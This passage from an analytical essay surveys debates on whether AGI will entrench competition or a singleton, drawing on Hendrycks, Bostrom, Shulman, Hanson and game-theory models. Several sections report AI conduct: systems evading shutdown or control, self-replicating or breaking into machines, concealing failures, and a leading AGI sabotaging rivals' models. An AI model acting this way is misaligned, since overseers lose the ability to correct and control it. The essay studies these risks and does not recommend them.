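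A **strong defensive advantage** would let a community live inefficiently, because nobody could conquer it. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, their inhabitants could keep hunting and gathering regardless of what happened on the mainland. Distance might one day protect groups in space in the same way. But a group would have to compete hard enough to secure its territory before it could live as it wanted, and Assadi is unsure that people would put off their enjoyment for so long.

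### A lower bound

If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three conditions fail, its probability must be at least as high as the probability that they all fail:

*P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)*

Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers, but suppose for illustration that the three factors are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Out of 100 possible futures, 50 have no world government. Of those 50, 30 also lack strong coordination, and of those 30, 21 also lack a strong defensive advantage. The bound is therefore 21%.

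The true figure could be higher, because some of the other 79 futures may go wrong too. For example, a world government might never use its power to restrain competition. The calculation also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI for long enough. A 10% chance that it doesn't would lower the figure from 21% to about 19%.

Assadi argues that dismissing the danger takes a lot of confidence. To get the bound below 1% in this example by changing only the first number, one would have to be about 98% sure that a world government will exist.

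The bound assumes that competition without any of the three safeguards always leads to an unchosen future. If it did so only 80% of the time, the bound would fall from 21% to about 17%. The factors are also easy to misjudge because they aren't independent. Strong defences make the world harder to conquer, so the absence of a world government is itself some evidence that defence is strong. An estimate of the last factor that ignores this would probably be too high. None of this makes the risk negligible, but a lower bound of this kind is far from showing that competition will persist, since these numbers imply that at least one safeguard exists in 79% of futures.

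### Wild AI and domesticated AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to AI systems themselves. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

- Individuals vary.
- Later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems seem to meet all three. Developers build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

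Hendrycks expects selfish AI systems to spread fastest. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI never to get caught. The rival's AI has more options and will sometimes do better, so other companies copy it. Similarly, an AI that is deeply entangled with a firm's daily operations is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. A few conscientious developers can't prevent this, since others will build less scrupulous systems that outcompete theirs. Hendrycks allows that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the process.

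Williams's case that competition would persist rests on what an AGI would want, while Hendrycks's rests on which AIs get copied. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees with Hendrycks but prefers his starting point. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures and says instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

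Boudry and Simon Friederich object that we can't infer from Lewontin's conditions what selection will favour. Dogs meet those conditions, since they vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by deciding which ones have puppies. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks shifts without saying so from this broad sense of natural selection to a narrower one, in which nobody is choosing. AI is closer to dogs than to wolves, because people decided what to build and release, and GPT-5 didn't come from GPT-4 competing in the wild.

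Market competition needn't change that. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and partly because of regulation. Boudry and Friederich also point to nuclear power, whose safety record improved despite early fears that competition would ruin it. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than either, since it has many uses and even its makers don't understand how it works. But for thousands of years breeders got the animals they wanted without knowing anything about genes.

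The reply succeeds against the idea that selection must make AI selfish. It is weaker against Bostrom and Assadi, because the breeders are competing too, so the world could remain as competitive as ever even if every AI were perfectly domesticated. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that people breed some dogs to be vicious, and that an army could breed AI to kill while keeping full control of its reproduction. Airline passengers pay for safety because they are on the plane. When the danger falls mainly on outsiders, customers have less reason to pay to avoid it, and the developer that takes more risks may win.

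Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human permission and competing for computing power and money. They accept that selection could well make such systems dangerous. In 2026 the debate turned to how close AI is to that point. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment does the selecting.

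*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that even breeding AI could go wrong, because any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for ways of escaping the control, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Farmers bred animals for traits such as meat or wool that didn't make them harder to manage, but developers breed AI for intelligence, which may make it harder to manage. AI also wouldn't have to reach AGI to become a threat, since the rabies virus manipulates its hosts without any intelligence.

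Boudry published a commentary calling the danger overstated. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three researchers cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other machines to do so. The experiments show that AI systems have some of the abilities they would need to go feral, though the researchers acknowledge that this isn't evidence of a population evolving. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that a language model gains nothing when it appears to deceive people, because its deception doesn't affect how many copies of it there will be.

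Selection can favour a model that conceals its failures. If users or developers prefer such a model because it seems more capable, they will keep it and train others like it. The concealment would then spread without any desire on the model's part, which is all Hendrycks's argument requires. How often this happens is an empirical question.

Both sides want to prevent the release of self-replicating AI agents, but they have no agreed way to tell when a system is close to being one. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for measurable limits that regulators could apply. Competition among people and firms doesn't depend on AI crossing a threshold, but the shift from bred to feral AI may, and nobody can yet say where that threshold is.

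### Why starting with cooperation wouldn't be enough

Competition could return even if, as Williams wants, a cooperative network is running the world before anyone builds AGI. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that a future without reproductive competition is probably unstable, because a single lineage that multiplies exponentially is enough to restart the competition. Even those with no interest in reproducing would then have to compete with that lineage's descendants for land and energy.

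A lineage that grows exponentially is dangerous even if it starts small. One that began with a billionth of the world's resources and doubled its holdings every year would hold all of them within thirty years. Expanding into space wouldn't help for long, because even at nearly the speed of light, the reachable territory grows much more slowly than a population that keeps doubling.

Schwitzgebel offers this as a guess, and he doesn't assume the contest would be hostile. Evolution often rewards cooperation, and superintelligent beings might work together on vast projects. Williams could add that if the pooling he expects within a DCI made its members more productive than outsiders, selection would favour the network. Hendrycks, too, thinks AI systems could form collective intelligences far better than human ones.

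Groups that cooperate internally can still compete with everyone else. Farming communities, for example, worked together and took foragers' land. If pooling always gave a network an advantage, a DCI that arrived after AGI would also win, and there would be no need to hurry. If pooling always put it at a disadvantage, even a DCI that arrived first would lose. The order of arrival matters only in the intermediate case, the stag hunt.

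Even if a DCI comes first, it has to defend its lead. Bostrom treats a cooperative network that covers only part of the world as one more local power, which rivals can outgrow. To be safe, the network would have to include everyone able to start a fast-growing lineage, or be able to stop or exclude those it left out. It would also have to police its own members, since any of them could defect. A network that did all this might have no central controller, but it would count as a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, which includes even a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. Delaying AGI until a DCI existed would not be enough to create such a network.

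## The case that the first AGI could end competition

If Bostrom is right that only a singleton can stop competition for good, AGI might be the quickest way to create one. A state or company with a large enough lead could use its AGI to keep everyone else from catching up. The result might be terrible, but it would prevent the permanent competition that Williams predicts.

### What a singleton could do

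According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it must have effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify. A government of the whole Earth wouldn't qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

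A singleton could contain a huge variety of people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security, and be almost unnoticeable from day to day.

All singletons can solve global coordination problems. In the prisoner's dilemma between two AI developers, suppose a singleton imposes a 3-point fine for racing. A developer that races would then get 2 points if the other held back and −2 if the other raced, while one that holds back would still get 3 and 0 respectively. Each developer therefore does better by holding back, so both get 3, and neither has to trust the other. Any fine above 2 points would work, as long as the singleton can detect racing and nobody can evade the fine.

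Bostrom's examples of such problems include arms races and a rush into space in which, the economist Robin Hanson predicted, colonists would burn up most of the available resources for speed. A singleton could also change which traits help their owners multiply, and so prevent the joyless futures that Bostrom fears unrestrained evolution could bring.

But Bostrom says that singletons can be good, bad or neutral. When one country among many adopts a ruinous policy, its neighbours overtake it, some of its people leave, and the rest can see that life is better elsewhere. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. Creating a singleton by force could also do great damage if the other powers were strong enough to resist.

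Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. He points to the long trend towards larger political units and to technologies such as better surveillance, though he says cryptography might work against central control. The trend is only weak evidence that political units will finally merge into one, because every earlier unit had outsiders to compete with, which gave its members a reason to stay together, and a world state would have no outsiders.

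### How an AGI could keep a constitution in force

A singleton would have to outlast its founders to end competition permanently. Past regimes have fallen because leaders died, armies mutinied or foreigners invaded. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove all these causes, and that people could use it to build institutions that pursue almost any goal for millions or even trillions of years.

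The institution would first need a lasting record of its goal. A written constitution leaves out most of what its authors thought, so later readers have to guess how it applies to new cases. An AGI could spend years discussing the constitution with its authors, and engineers could then store the whole AGI to judge future disputes.

Digital copies needn't degrade. Suppose each copy of some data has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a given year, and a computer compares the copies annually and restores the majority version. With three copies, the chance of restoring a wrong version is about 0.03% a year, and with five it is about 0.001%. Each further pair of copies cuts the risk by another large factor. This calculation assumes errors are independent, but an earthquake could destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would also keep copies in distant places.

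Keeping an AGI's goals stable while it learns is harder than storing them. An AGI that governs a changing world has to keep learning about it, and its goals might shift as it learns, as people's do. Error correction can't prevent this, because the computer would be working correctly. The paper proposes checking later systems against the original. The institution restarts an unaltered copy of the first AGI, explains the situation and asks it to judge what a later system is doing. Since a slanted explanation could mislead the copy, the institution can start several, present the evidence to them in different orders and have them debate it. It can also reset ordinary AI workers frequently and test them in simulated crises. If some argument reliably changed the AGIs' values, the institution could keep them away from it, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophy or even technological progress.

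Finally, the institution has to defend itself. Human rulers depend on soldiers and officials who may desert them, whereas this institution could do all its essential work with loyal AGIs. It could also afford to have AGIs watch everyone. The paper estimates that in 2022 it cost around $10 an hour to rent computing power comparable to that of a human brain, and the price is likely to fall. Less surveillance might be enough, as long as nobody could build weapons of mass destruction, assemble a rival of similar strength or escape into space.

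The paper makes the strong assumptions that AGI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and that people know how to give it the goals they intend. Its argument about self-defence also assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. That last assumption makes alignment easier, since an institution that can ban rival AIs can use slow, expensive and thoroughly tested ones. But it also means that the paper gives a much better explanation of how a singleton could keep power than of how it would get it.

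Finnveden and his co-authors are confident about storage and self-defence, but less so about preventing changes in values, because they can't rule out every possible cause. They find it easier to defend the claim that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, where complete stagnation would be enough, than trillions of years in space, where alien civilisations might interrupt it. They mainly argue that such an institution is feasible. They don't claim that it would be possible as soon as AGI arrived, or that anyone will build one, and most people might never want a regime they couldn't later change.

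The mechanism is neutral between competition and cooperation. The stored goal could be to preserve democracy, to ban certain weapons or to honour a particular religion. This is a problem for Williams, because of two worlds in which AGI came first, one could end up competitive and the other cooperative, depending on what people told the AGI to preserve.

### Treaties that AGI enforces

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill extends the idea to countries that remain independent. Two rivals could agree on a treaty, give an AGI the goal of upholding it, and make sure all their military and law-enforcement AIs and robots obeyed it. Each would have to verify that the other had done so. MacAskill thinks this would be possible, at least in principle, once researchers understand neural networks well enough to tell what goals an AI has.

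Such a treaty would help with promises that nobody can now trust. For example, a stronger country could credibly promise not to use newly gained territory to demand more if its own weapons would refuse to break the settlement. Finnveden and his co-authors similarly suggest that groups with different values could design AIs to represent a compromise between them, and give those AIs the military means to enforce it.

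An enforced agreement is a more serious challenge to Williams than world conquest, because it doesn't require anyone to win. If two developers race, they get 1 each, but an enforced agreement would give them 3 each, so both gain by signing. A developer that expected to win the race and get 5 would have less reason to sign, which suggests that agreement is easiest while rivals are evenly matched or can't tell who is ahead.

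Verification is the treaty's weak point. The warhead-software contest showed how well programmers can hide a flaw in ordinary code, and neural networks are much harder to read. Even if inspectors could read every AI they were shown, one secret factory of disloyal robots might defeat the treaty.

MacAskill also describes ways in which particular values could last without a treaty or a constitution. Rulers might become immortal, either biologically or as software. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But immortality alone may matter less than this suggests. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have held power for only four more years if dictators did not age.

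People might also design their artificial or biological successors to share their values. A dictator wouldn't need to spy on citizens whose designers had made them sincerely loyal. Someone who could edit their own mind might make their faith unshakeable and add a desire to keep it that way.

Defence might also become much easier than attack. If nobody could conquer an occupied star system, for example, whoever settled it first could keep it indefinitely. This would end wars of conquest but leave many independent powers. The prospect of permanent ownership would, however, make the initial race for territory more intense.

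MacAskill thinks even a brief hold on power could become permanent through what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to become secure for the next 20, and then for the next 40. His argument depends on the risk of the government falling continuing to shrink. He gives no figures for this risk, but if it were 10% in the first period and halved in each later one, the government would have about an 81% chance of never falling. If the risk stayed at 10% per period, the government would certainly fall eventually.

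### Copies that sacrifice themselves

Evolution might also produce cooperation within groups without anybody planning it. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers uploaded human minds that are willing to die for a group of related copies. He calls such a group a superorganism, like a colony of ants.

An upload's willingness to die would have economic value. People work far better when they are rested and interested, so an employer could save an upload's mind in that state, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A group could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the most successful and delete the others. Members of a superorganism would agree to these deletions, which an upload that cared about its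 own survival would resist.

Shulman thinks a mind needn't be strange to accept deletion. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Somebody with that view might regard being deleted and replaced with last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion as soldiers accept death for their country.

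Selection would then favour superorganisms. If uploads could multiply until their wages barely covered the cost of their hardware, groups that were even slightly more productive could outbid everyone else for computing power. A country that banned superorganisms might soon fall behind one that allowed them. Edge's *The False Allure of Group Selection* quotes the biologist E. O. Wilson's similar claim about evolution in general, that "groups of altruistic individuals beat groups of selfish individuals".

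Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AIs conflicts with this less than it seems. A copy that dies so that its lineage can expand is selfish in his sense, because the other copies carry nearly the same information.

Rivalry between lineages could become more dangerous as cooperation within them improved. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a surprise attack but certain to lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. Fear of such a catastrophe deters ordinary people from attacking. A superorganism could replace its dead members with new copies, so it might accept the loss.

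The same abilities could also help superorganisms make peace. Shulman suggests that states that distrust each other could send joint inspection teams of copies from each side. The inspectors would run inside a program whose code everyone could read, send only short public messages, and return to an earlier saved state after each inspection, so they couldn't carry military secrets home. Enough such agreements could together form a singleton. Shulman therefore expects superorganisms to reduce the danger of endless competition but increase the danger of a singleton with bad values.

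### Hanson's objections

Hanson doubts that shared values would unite anything as large as the world. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias, 2011), he observes that successful species and organisations share values much more on small scales than on large ones, for example more within one brain than across a family or species, and more within a team or firm than across a nation or the world. Parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and their values may change as they do. Preventing that has serious drawbacks. A group that used only fresh copies of one mind would lose what its members learned in different jobs, and a copy that was best on average might be worse at every job than a specialist.

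Hanson also thinks property rights and contracts could achieve most of what Shulman wants from self-sacrifice. An upload could agree before its creation to run only as long as it could pay for its hardware. Hanson concludes that organisations of uploads would be at most somewhat larger than today's. This seems right about production, but contracts need an authority to enforce them, and there is often none between states. Joint inspection teams would be most useful there.

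In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), a response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson separates two processes that he thinks MacAskill mixes up. An immortal power might take over the world and impose its values, or competition among many powers might gradually make the fittest values the most common. Immortality isn't enough for a takeover, since immortal beings could keep competing with one another. It also doesn't guarantee stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values change, and software becomes harder to maintain even though it doesn't age.

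*AGI and Lock-in*, published the following year, answers the point about stability better than the point about takeover. The institution it describes relies on an unaltered original as well as long life, and nations have never had such an original. Software decays mainly because programmers keep modifying it for new hardware and new customers, while an archived copy stays the same. But the archived copy becomes obsolete, and an institution that refused to change could survive only if no rival was left to overtake it. Its stability therefore depends on the dominance that the paper assumes, and Hanson doubts that any one power will achieve that dominance through a sudden leap in AI.

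Even a dominant power might decay from within. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?* lists things that tend to lose flexibility with age, including legal codes, large firms and empires. Industries with only a few firms also tend to innovate less. Hanson leaves open whether a world government would go the same way. If it did, AGI might only have interrupted competition, which could return when the government broke up.

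Hanson now worries about a competent world government as well as an incompetent one. Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* considers one that used "futarchy", a system he has long promoted in which betting markets judge which policies would best achieve agreed goals. If its goal were to preserve itself while keeping its residents content, such a government might suppress rivals very effectively as humanity drifted comfortably towards extinction. His objections are therefore strongest against the idea that AGI would quickly produce a singleton. He takes the danger of a lasting one seriously, and criticises MacAskill for overlooking how a central power set up to limit competition could lock in its own values.

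### One AGI or several

Whether the first AGI could take over depends on how far ahead it is and how fast it improves. Millidge (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that its capability would have to double in much less time than its lead over its nearest rival. Suppose the lead is six months and both developers improve at the same exponential rate. If capability doubles every month, the leader stays 64 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every six months, the leader stays only twice as capable.

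Several things could slow the doubling. Training a new model took three to six months when Millidge was writing, so a developer with a short lead would complete very few rounds of improvement before its rivals caught up. Extra chips and electricity also take months or years to obtain, and each gain in performance seems to need disproportionately more computing power. But an AGI might learn to improve itself without retraining, much as a person learns better ways to think. Millidge leans only weakly against runaway improvement.

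A leading AGI would then have to turn its intelligence into power before the others caught up. Winning elections or buying up the world's computing capacity would probably take too long. A cyberattack could be much faster, since an AGI that got into a rival's computers could delete the rival's models or introduce hard-to-find faults. But defenders would also have capable AI, and Millidge is uncertain whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage.

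If no AGI wins, the world might keep several powerful AIs or a very large number. People could then learn from mistakes with early systems, and a single hostile AI needn't be fatal if defence were at least as easy as attack and enough other AIs were trustworthy. But the pressures Hendrycks and Bostrom describe would continue, and AIs that spent no effort on helping people might outcompete those that did.

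Slow progress makes sudden conquest less likely, but it doesn't rule out a singleton. The large institution in *AGI and Lock-in* could come from an agreement among most of the world's powers. A slower race would give them more time to negotiate an agreement, but also more time to quarrel.

### An end to rivalry without cooperation

A power that defeated all its rivals would end the race between them, but their relations wouldn't be cooperative. Cooperative agents give up possible gains because others do too, whereas the losers in a conquest have no choice. Suppose the power that fines developers for racing also takes 2.5 points from each as tribute. They still hold back, but each is left with 0.5 points, less than the 1 they got by racing. An enforced treaty that both had freely signed would be different, since each would have accepted the limits in exchange for the other accepting them too.

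Williams could reply that a ruler who takes resources from helpless subjects is still behaving competitively. That is true in a broad sense, and a selfish singleton could make such behaviour last for a very long time. But whether it did would depend on its goals, and the arms races and escalating power struggles that Williams predicts require rivals.

On Williams's own terms, centralisation is more likely to be permanent than competition. He describes the AGI-first outcome as a "centralization attractor", and also expects it to produce "unstable competitive equilibria". If centralisation continues to completion, one power remains and the rivalry stops. If the competitive equilibria are unstable, they will give way to something else. A centralised order could be a tyranny or a government that protects everyone.

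That would change what people should do before AGI arrives. Delay could still be valuable, because it would give rivals time to agree on a treaty or prevent one group from seizing power. But if the first dominant AGI could preserve almost any goal for millions of years, the choice of goal would matter enormously, and Williams would be wrong to treat alignment as less important than the order of arrival.

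## The case that competition can be reversed, and what the models show

Williams's three equations don't by themselves show that competition would be permanent. Williams leaves out the most important part of two of them (the payoffs in one and the function *f* in the other) and doesn't work out what the third implies. Mathematicians and game theorists have studied all three kinds of equation for decades. With standard choices for the missing parts, competition is hard to leave and usually gets harder to leave the longer it lasts, but it is permanent only under extra assumptions.

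### When the order of arrival matters

In the replicator equation, a strategy with a fixed advantage takes over from any starting mix, so it makes no difference which strategy arrives first. Williams wants to prove the opposite. For early events to decide the outcome, the payoffs have to change with the share of cooperators, *x*, so that cooperating has the higher payoff once enough others cooperate.

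The prisoner's dilemma between the two AI developers doesn't have this property if they play only once. Defecting is then the better choice for every *x*, so there is no threshold above which cooperation spreads.

Repetition changes this. Suppose that after each round the same pair plays again with probability δ (delta). Some agents are reciprocators, who play "tit-for-tat": they cooperate in the first round and then copy whatever their partner did last. The rest always defect. If δ is 0.9, a pair plays ten rounds on average, and the expected totals are:

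| | Against a reciprocator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator gets | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defector gets | 14 | 10 |

Two reciprocators each earn 3 in each of the ten rounds. When a defector meets a reciprocator, the defector earns 5 in the first round and the reciprocator earns nothing, then both earn 1 in each of the other nine.

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Reciprocating pays more when 30*x* + 9(1 − *x*) is greater than 14*x* + 10(1 − *x*), which happens when *x* is above 1/17, or about 6%. If δ is only 0.6, a pair plays two and a half rounds on average and the threshold rises to 50%. The general formula is:

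*x\* = (1 − δ) / (3δ − 1)*

When the probability of another round, δ, is 0.5 or less, no starting share of reciprocators is large enough for tit-for-tat to outperform constant defection, as in a game played only once. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) describes the same pattern for slightly different payoffs. When another round is likely enough, both strategies are stable, and which one takes over depends on the starting mixture.

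So path dependence is possible, but the threshold depends on conditions that people can change. If δ is 0.6 and 20% of agents are reciprocators, they lose, because they would need to be a majority to spread. If regulators then gave AI agents lasting identities, so that the same partners kept meeting and δ rose to 0.9, that 20% would be far above the threshold and cooperation would spread.

Delay makes reversal harder. With δ at 0.6, the reciprocators' share falls from 20% to 6% in about 1.8 units of the equation's time (the units are arbitrary), and after that it is too late to raise δ to 0.9. Raising it to 0.99 would still work, because that lowers the threshold to about 0.5%, but the share drops below that after about 4.5 units. The calculation gives a definite meaning to Williams's phrase "increasingly difficult over time", because the later δ is raised, the higher it has to go.

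### Why the way back costs more

For the state equation, a common choice is:

*dS/dt = S − S³ + λ*

Here *S* is near −1 in a decentralised world and near 1 in a centralised one. The first term is feedback that increases the lead of whichever side is ahead, and the second term limits that lead. Outside pressure, λ, favours centralisation when positive and decentralisation when negative. Griss Salas and King (2026), in *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis*, use an equation of this form to test a method for steering systems with several stable states.

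Suppose a decentralised world starts with λ at 0 and *S* at −1. If commercial and military incentives slowly raise λ, *S* changes little at first, reaching only −0.79 when λ is 0.3. Just above λ = 0.385, the decentralised state vanishes and *S* jumps to about 1.15. Bringing λ back to 0 doesn't undo the jump, because *S* then settles at 1. To restore decentralisation, governments would have to push λ below −0.385, where the centralised state vanishes, which means lowering λ by twice as much as it rose to cause the jump.

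That is hysteresis, and it is compatible with a return. Griss Salas and King designed their method to learn a system's behaviour from data and then adjust the outside pressure continuously, so that it can take the system round a hysteresis loop and back. Governments, unlike a computer controlling a simulation, can't set λ to any value they choose.

Williams describes a critical value *S_c* beyond which centralisation is irreversible. In this equation, the dividing line between the two basins moves when λ changes. With λ at 0, the line is at *S* = 0, so a world at *S* = 0.2 drifts towards centralisation. If policy lowers λ to −0.3, the line moves to about 0.34 and the same world drifts back. The point of no return therefore depends on the policies in place, and under some policies there is none.

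Centralisation would be permanent if nobody could get λ below −0.385. It would be harder to leave if the feedback were stronger. Doubling the first term to 2*S* moves the tipping points to about ±1.09, nearly three times as far from zero. Removing that term leaves a single stable state for each value of λ and no hysteresis. Williams's conclusion therefore depends on how strong the feedback is and how far policy can move λ, and he estimates neither in his paper.

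A system that crosses a tipping point can still recover if the pressure on it eases soon enough. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, found that a slowly responding system recovers as long as the largest excess over the threshold, multiplied by the square of the time spent above it, stays below a certain limit. Halving the time therefore allows four times the excess.

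Their example is a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, which shuts down if the land reflects too much sunlight. The threshold is a reflectivity of about 0.53. Exceeding it by 0.02 for 11 units of the model's time did no lasting damage, but exceeding it by 0.03 for 13.3 units ended the monsoon. In the equation for *S*, the same rule allows λ to exceed its tipping point by 0.01 for about 15 units of time, or by 0.04 for about half as long. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) derives a similar condition for a system that a slower system pushes past its threshold.

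The rule holds only for small excesses and gradual changes. Random disturbances can also tip a system that would otherwise have recovered. Politically, the hard part would be noticing the threshold in time, because the world still looks much the same during a safe overshoot.

### Learners that tip in both directions

In both equations so far, a whole population or world changes by a fixed rule. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) shows the same loop in agents that learn from rewards. The paper uses its title phrase for the ability of a group of intelligent decision-makers to act together to improve their common welfare. This is broader than Williams's DCI, since the group may have a leader and needn't be able to solve every kind of problem.

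It is also easier to measure. Barfuss and colleagues suggest using the size of the cooperative basin of attraction, meaning the proportion of starting points from which a group ends up cooperating. For the population of reciprocators and defectors, that proportion is 50% when δ is 0.6 and 94% when δ is 0.9. If researchers could estimate it for real networks of AI agents, they could tell whether cooperation was becoming easier or harder to reach, which nobody can do with *S_c*.

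In the example, two agents share an environment, and each can contribute to a common good or free-ride. Each free-rider adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the environment collapses at the next step. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 at every step until the environment recovers, which has a 1% chance of happening at each step.

The result depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agents value a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. Both agents learn to free-ride wherever they start if the factor is below 0.7, and both learn to contribute if it is above 0.85. Either outcome is stable between those values.

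Barfuss and colleagues then changed the discount factor slowly while the agents went on learning. Two agents that had settled into free-riding switched to cooperation only when the factor rose to about 0.83. When it fell again, they kept cooperating until it reached 0.7. Cooperation therefore recovered from total defection without a central authority or punishment between the agents, but restoring it took more patience than maintaining it would have.

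This model has only two agents and a world with two conditions, so it shows what can happen rather than what will. Its results also give reason for caution about calling any outcome permanent. Two runs that began almost identically, close to the boundary between the basins, seemed to have settled after about 180 steps. They stayed there for more than 200 further steps, then moved to opposite outcomes. Learning can also take about ten times as long near the boundary as far from it. The researchers suggest that such slowing could serve as an early warning, which would give Williams's proposed monitoring of AI development a specific signal to track.

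### Following the crowd

The equation for where newcomers go is already complete. If each newcomer adds one connection to the network it joins, the equation describes a Pólya urn, a well-understood process in probability theory. An urn contains red and black balls. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever.

Suppose the AGI network starts with 9 connections and the DCI network with 1. The next newcomer joins AGI with probability 90%. If it does, AGI's share rises to 91%, and if it doesn't, the share falls to 82%, so the average share stays at 90%, both at this step and at every later one. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the full distribution of the final share. For this starting point, the probability that AGI's final share is below *s* is *s*⁹. The probability that it ends below 50% is therefore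 (½)⁹, or about 0.2%, and the probability that it ends above 99% is about 9%.

A leader is therefore very likely to stay ahead, but it never gets a monopoly. The smaller network keeps gaining members forever, usually at a modest rate. Williams argues that once the AGI network passes a certain size, it attracts nearly everyone, but his formula doesn't imply that.

The urn is strongly path dependent. If each network starts with a single connection, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and the first few arrivals have most of the influence. Pemantle notes that economists rediscovered this behaviour and named it "lock-in". In this sense, lock-in means that a market share becomes fixed, and that share could as easily be 55% as 95%.

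The result is sensitive to small changes in the rule. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, let a network's attraction grow faster or more slowly than its size, and let one network be more appealing than another of the same size. With two networks, the long-run results are:

| As a network grows, its attraction rises | If both are equally appealing | If one is more appealing |
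|---|---|---|
| More slowly than its size | They end up equal, whatever the start | Both survive, and the more appealing one is larger |
| In proportion to its size | They keep lasting shares, set largely by early luck | The more appealing one takes almost everything, whatever the start |
| Faster than its size | One takes everything, usually the early leader | One takes everything, and both size and appeal count |

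Only the last row contains the monopoly that Williams describes. If attraction grows with the square of size, and one network has 9 connections while the other has 1, the next newcomer joins the leader with probability 81/82, and there is an 89% chance that nobody ever joins the smaller network again. *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* describes the same effect among many competing sites as "winner take all", with one site linked to almost every other.

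In a large market that followed this rule, a challenger facing a nine-to-one lead would have to be more than nine times as appealing to have a good chance of winning. The required advantage grows as the leader pulls further ahead, so here too reversal gets harder with delay.

The challenger's prospects are much better in the middle row, at least in theory. If DCI were twice as appealing as AGI and started with 10 connections against 90, the two would draw level at about 810 each. But if DCI were only 10% more appealing, the AGI network would have to grow about 3.5 billion-fold before DCI caught up. So even if the result holds "whatever the start", catching up may take too long to help anyone alive when the competition begins.

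Determining which row describes AI requires evidence that is hard to get. Gottfried and Grosskinsky say that the strength of such feedback can barely be measured in real markets. Shared data and tools might make a large AI network disproportionately attractive, while congestion, high prices or distrust of a dominant supplier might have the opposite effect.

Connections between the networks could matter even more. In a variant called Friedman's urn, each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the other. Pemantle reports that the shares then always converge to one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other. An equivalent rule for AI would require anyone who joins one network to open some connections to its rival as well.

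How well that worked would depend on how many connections the rule required. If each newcomer made nine connections to its own network and one to the other, a 90% share would fall to about 70% once the total had grown 32-fold, which is conceivable. At 1,000 to 1, the same change would require the total to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰, when the known universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

The urn model also assumes that nobody ever leaves, which favours whoever is ahead. Real users and firms switch suppliers. If the total instead stays fixed and members leave one at a time at random, each replaced by a newcomer who follows Williams's formula, one network eventually gets everybody. The chance that it is the smaller network equals that network's starting share, 10% in this case.

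### Mistakes and waiting times

As in the stag hunt with noise, random mistakes eventually move a population out of even a stable outcome. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) and *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) show more generally that when two outcomes are stable and mistakes are rare, a population spends almost all its time in the outcome that takes more mistakes to leave.

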